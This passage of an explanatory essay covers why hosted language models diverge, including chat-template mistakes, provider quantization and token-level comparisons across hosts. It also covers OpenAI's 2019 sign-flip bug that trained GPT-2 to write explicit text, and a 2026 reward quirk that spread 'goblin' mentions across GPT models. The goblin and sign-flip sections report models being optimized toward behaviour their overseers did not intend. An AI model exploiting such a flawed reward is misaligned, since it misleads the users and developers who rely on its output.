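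Some of these differences come from mistakes in the chat template rather than from arithmetic. A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends, so a mistake in it gives the model a different prompt. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to make Kimi K2 running on vLLM match the tool calls of Moonshot's own service. Its main advice is to use versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates.

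Moonshot now runs six tests to separate possible causes. The first checks the sampling settings. Another uses the model's long answers to AIME 2025 mathematics problems to reveal cache faults and quantization damage that short tests can miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

*Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Their accuracy on AIME 2025 ranged from 41.5 to 51.0 percent, a gap of 9.5 points, although the caption accompanying these numbers gives 12.5. The paper attributes the gap to fast versions that use the 8-bit format FP8. That is plausible, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap is about three problems. The best and worst of 19 services would also differ somewhat by chance, even if all 19 were identical.

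*DiFR* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing tokens instead of test scores. The researchers sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama-3.1-8B under greedy decoding and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. They then scored how far each host's tokens departed from those their own bf16 copy of the model would have chosen. The scores varied substantially, with Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra further from the reference than the other two. A high score could come from heavy quantization or from a different chat template, so the researchers treat it as evidence that a host runs the model differently, not that its answers are worse.

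### A reversed reward during training

The faults in Claude and ChatGPT made replies wrong in no particular direction. A 2019 bug at OpenAI instead trained a model to write fluent text of the kind that human raters had marked worst.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used reinforcement learning to make GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million weights, continue stories in a particular style. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model r to predict these choices, then adjusted GPT-2 to increase

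R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the start of the story, y is the continuation, π is the model in training and ρ is the model before this training. The second term penalises π for drifting from ρ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the model could learn to produce nonsense that scores well under r.

While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty. OpenAI doesn't print the faulty formula. The likeliest reading is that reversing all of R turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting, and the second reversal turned it back into a penalty. The model was then maximising

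−r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The bug reversed the reward, so such text scored highest and the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggested that letting any rater stop the training could have prevented this.

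### Why training amplified the error

The formula for the reward explains why the text was both fluent and bad. With the correct sign, the model that maximises the average of R gives each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With the reversed sign, r becomes −r. Gibberish stays rare in both cases because ρ, the original model, gives it almost no probability, but the preference among fluent continuations reverses. If two continuations were equally probable before training and had rewards of +2 and −2, with β set to 0.5, correct training would make the better one about 3,000 times (e^8) as probable as the worse one. Reversed training would make it about 1/3,000 as probable. The optimization is equally strong in both cases, so reversed training is as effective at finding text that raters dislike as correct training is at finding text they like.

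Training reaches such a result through many small steps. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled continuations per run, in batches of 1,024 for the style tasks, and adjusted the weights four times per batch, or about 7,800 times in all. Adjustments of equal size would together move the weights about 88 times (√7,800) as far as one adjustment if their directions were random, and 7,800 times as far if they all pointed the same way. Real adjustments fall somewhere in between, but a reversed reward pushes all of them towards the same bad outcome. Each adjustment also makes low-rated text more common in the next batch, which gives the training more examples to reinforce.

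When a fault occurs in a finished model, no training process checks whether the output is bad and adjusts the weights to make it worse. An error from the faulty kernels in ChatGPT could spread through one reply, but the next conversation started from the same weights. If the direction of an error is unrelated to what the model learned, the error is very unlikely to produce one specific kind of fluent bad behaviour, for the same reason that random noise rarely moves a model far along the refusal direction.

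Software can also optimize replies after training, though more weakly. Some systems generate many candidate replies and use a reward model to choose the best, as in the test by Shewale and colleagues with 64 candidates. A reversed sign in that choice would return the worst of the 64 every time. The system could then give coherent, harmful replies, but none worse than the worst candidate the model had generated.

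Training can partly compensate for a flaw in the model's own arithmetic, so it doesn't amplify every error. But the reward defines what counts as an improvement, so training can't correct a wrong reward without another source of information, such as a person who reads the output.

A much milder reward error spread through several of OpenAI's models before the company found it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score replies higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many mentions per reply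 as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The habit also spread to replies outside that personality. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI then found many replies with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so text from earlier models could pass the habit to a later one. Each reply was close to normal on its own, and an accuracy test would not have caught the change. Users and employees noticed it because it kept recurring.

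The two kinds of error also need different repairs. Claude and ChatGPT worked normally again once engineers replaced the faulty software, because their weights had not changed. A model that has learned from a faulty reward keeps the behaviour after the developer corrects the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI traced the goblins to their source, so the company added an instruction in Codex to suppress them.
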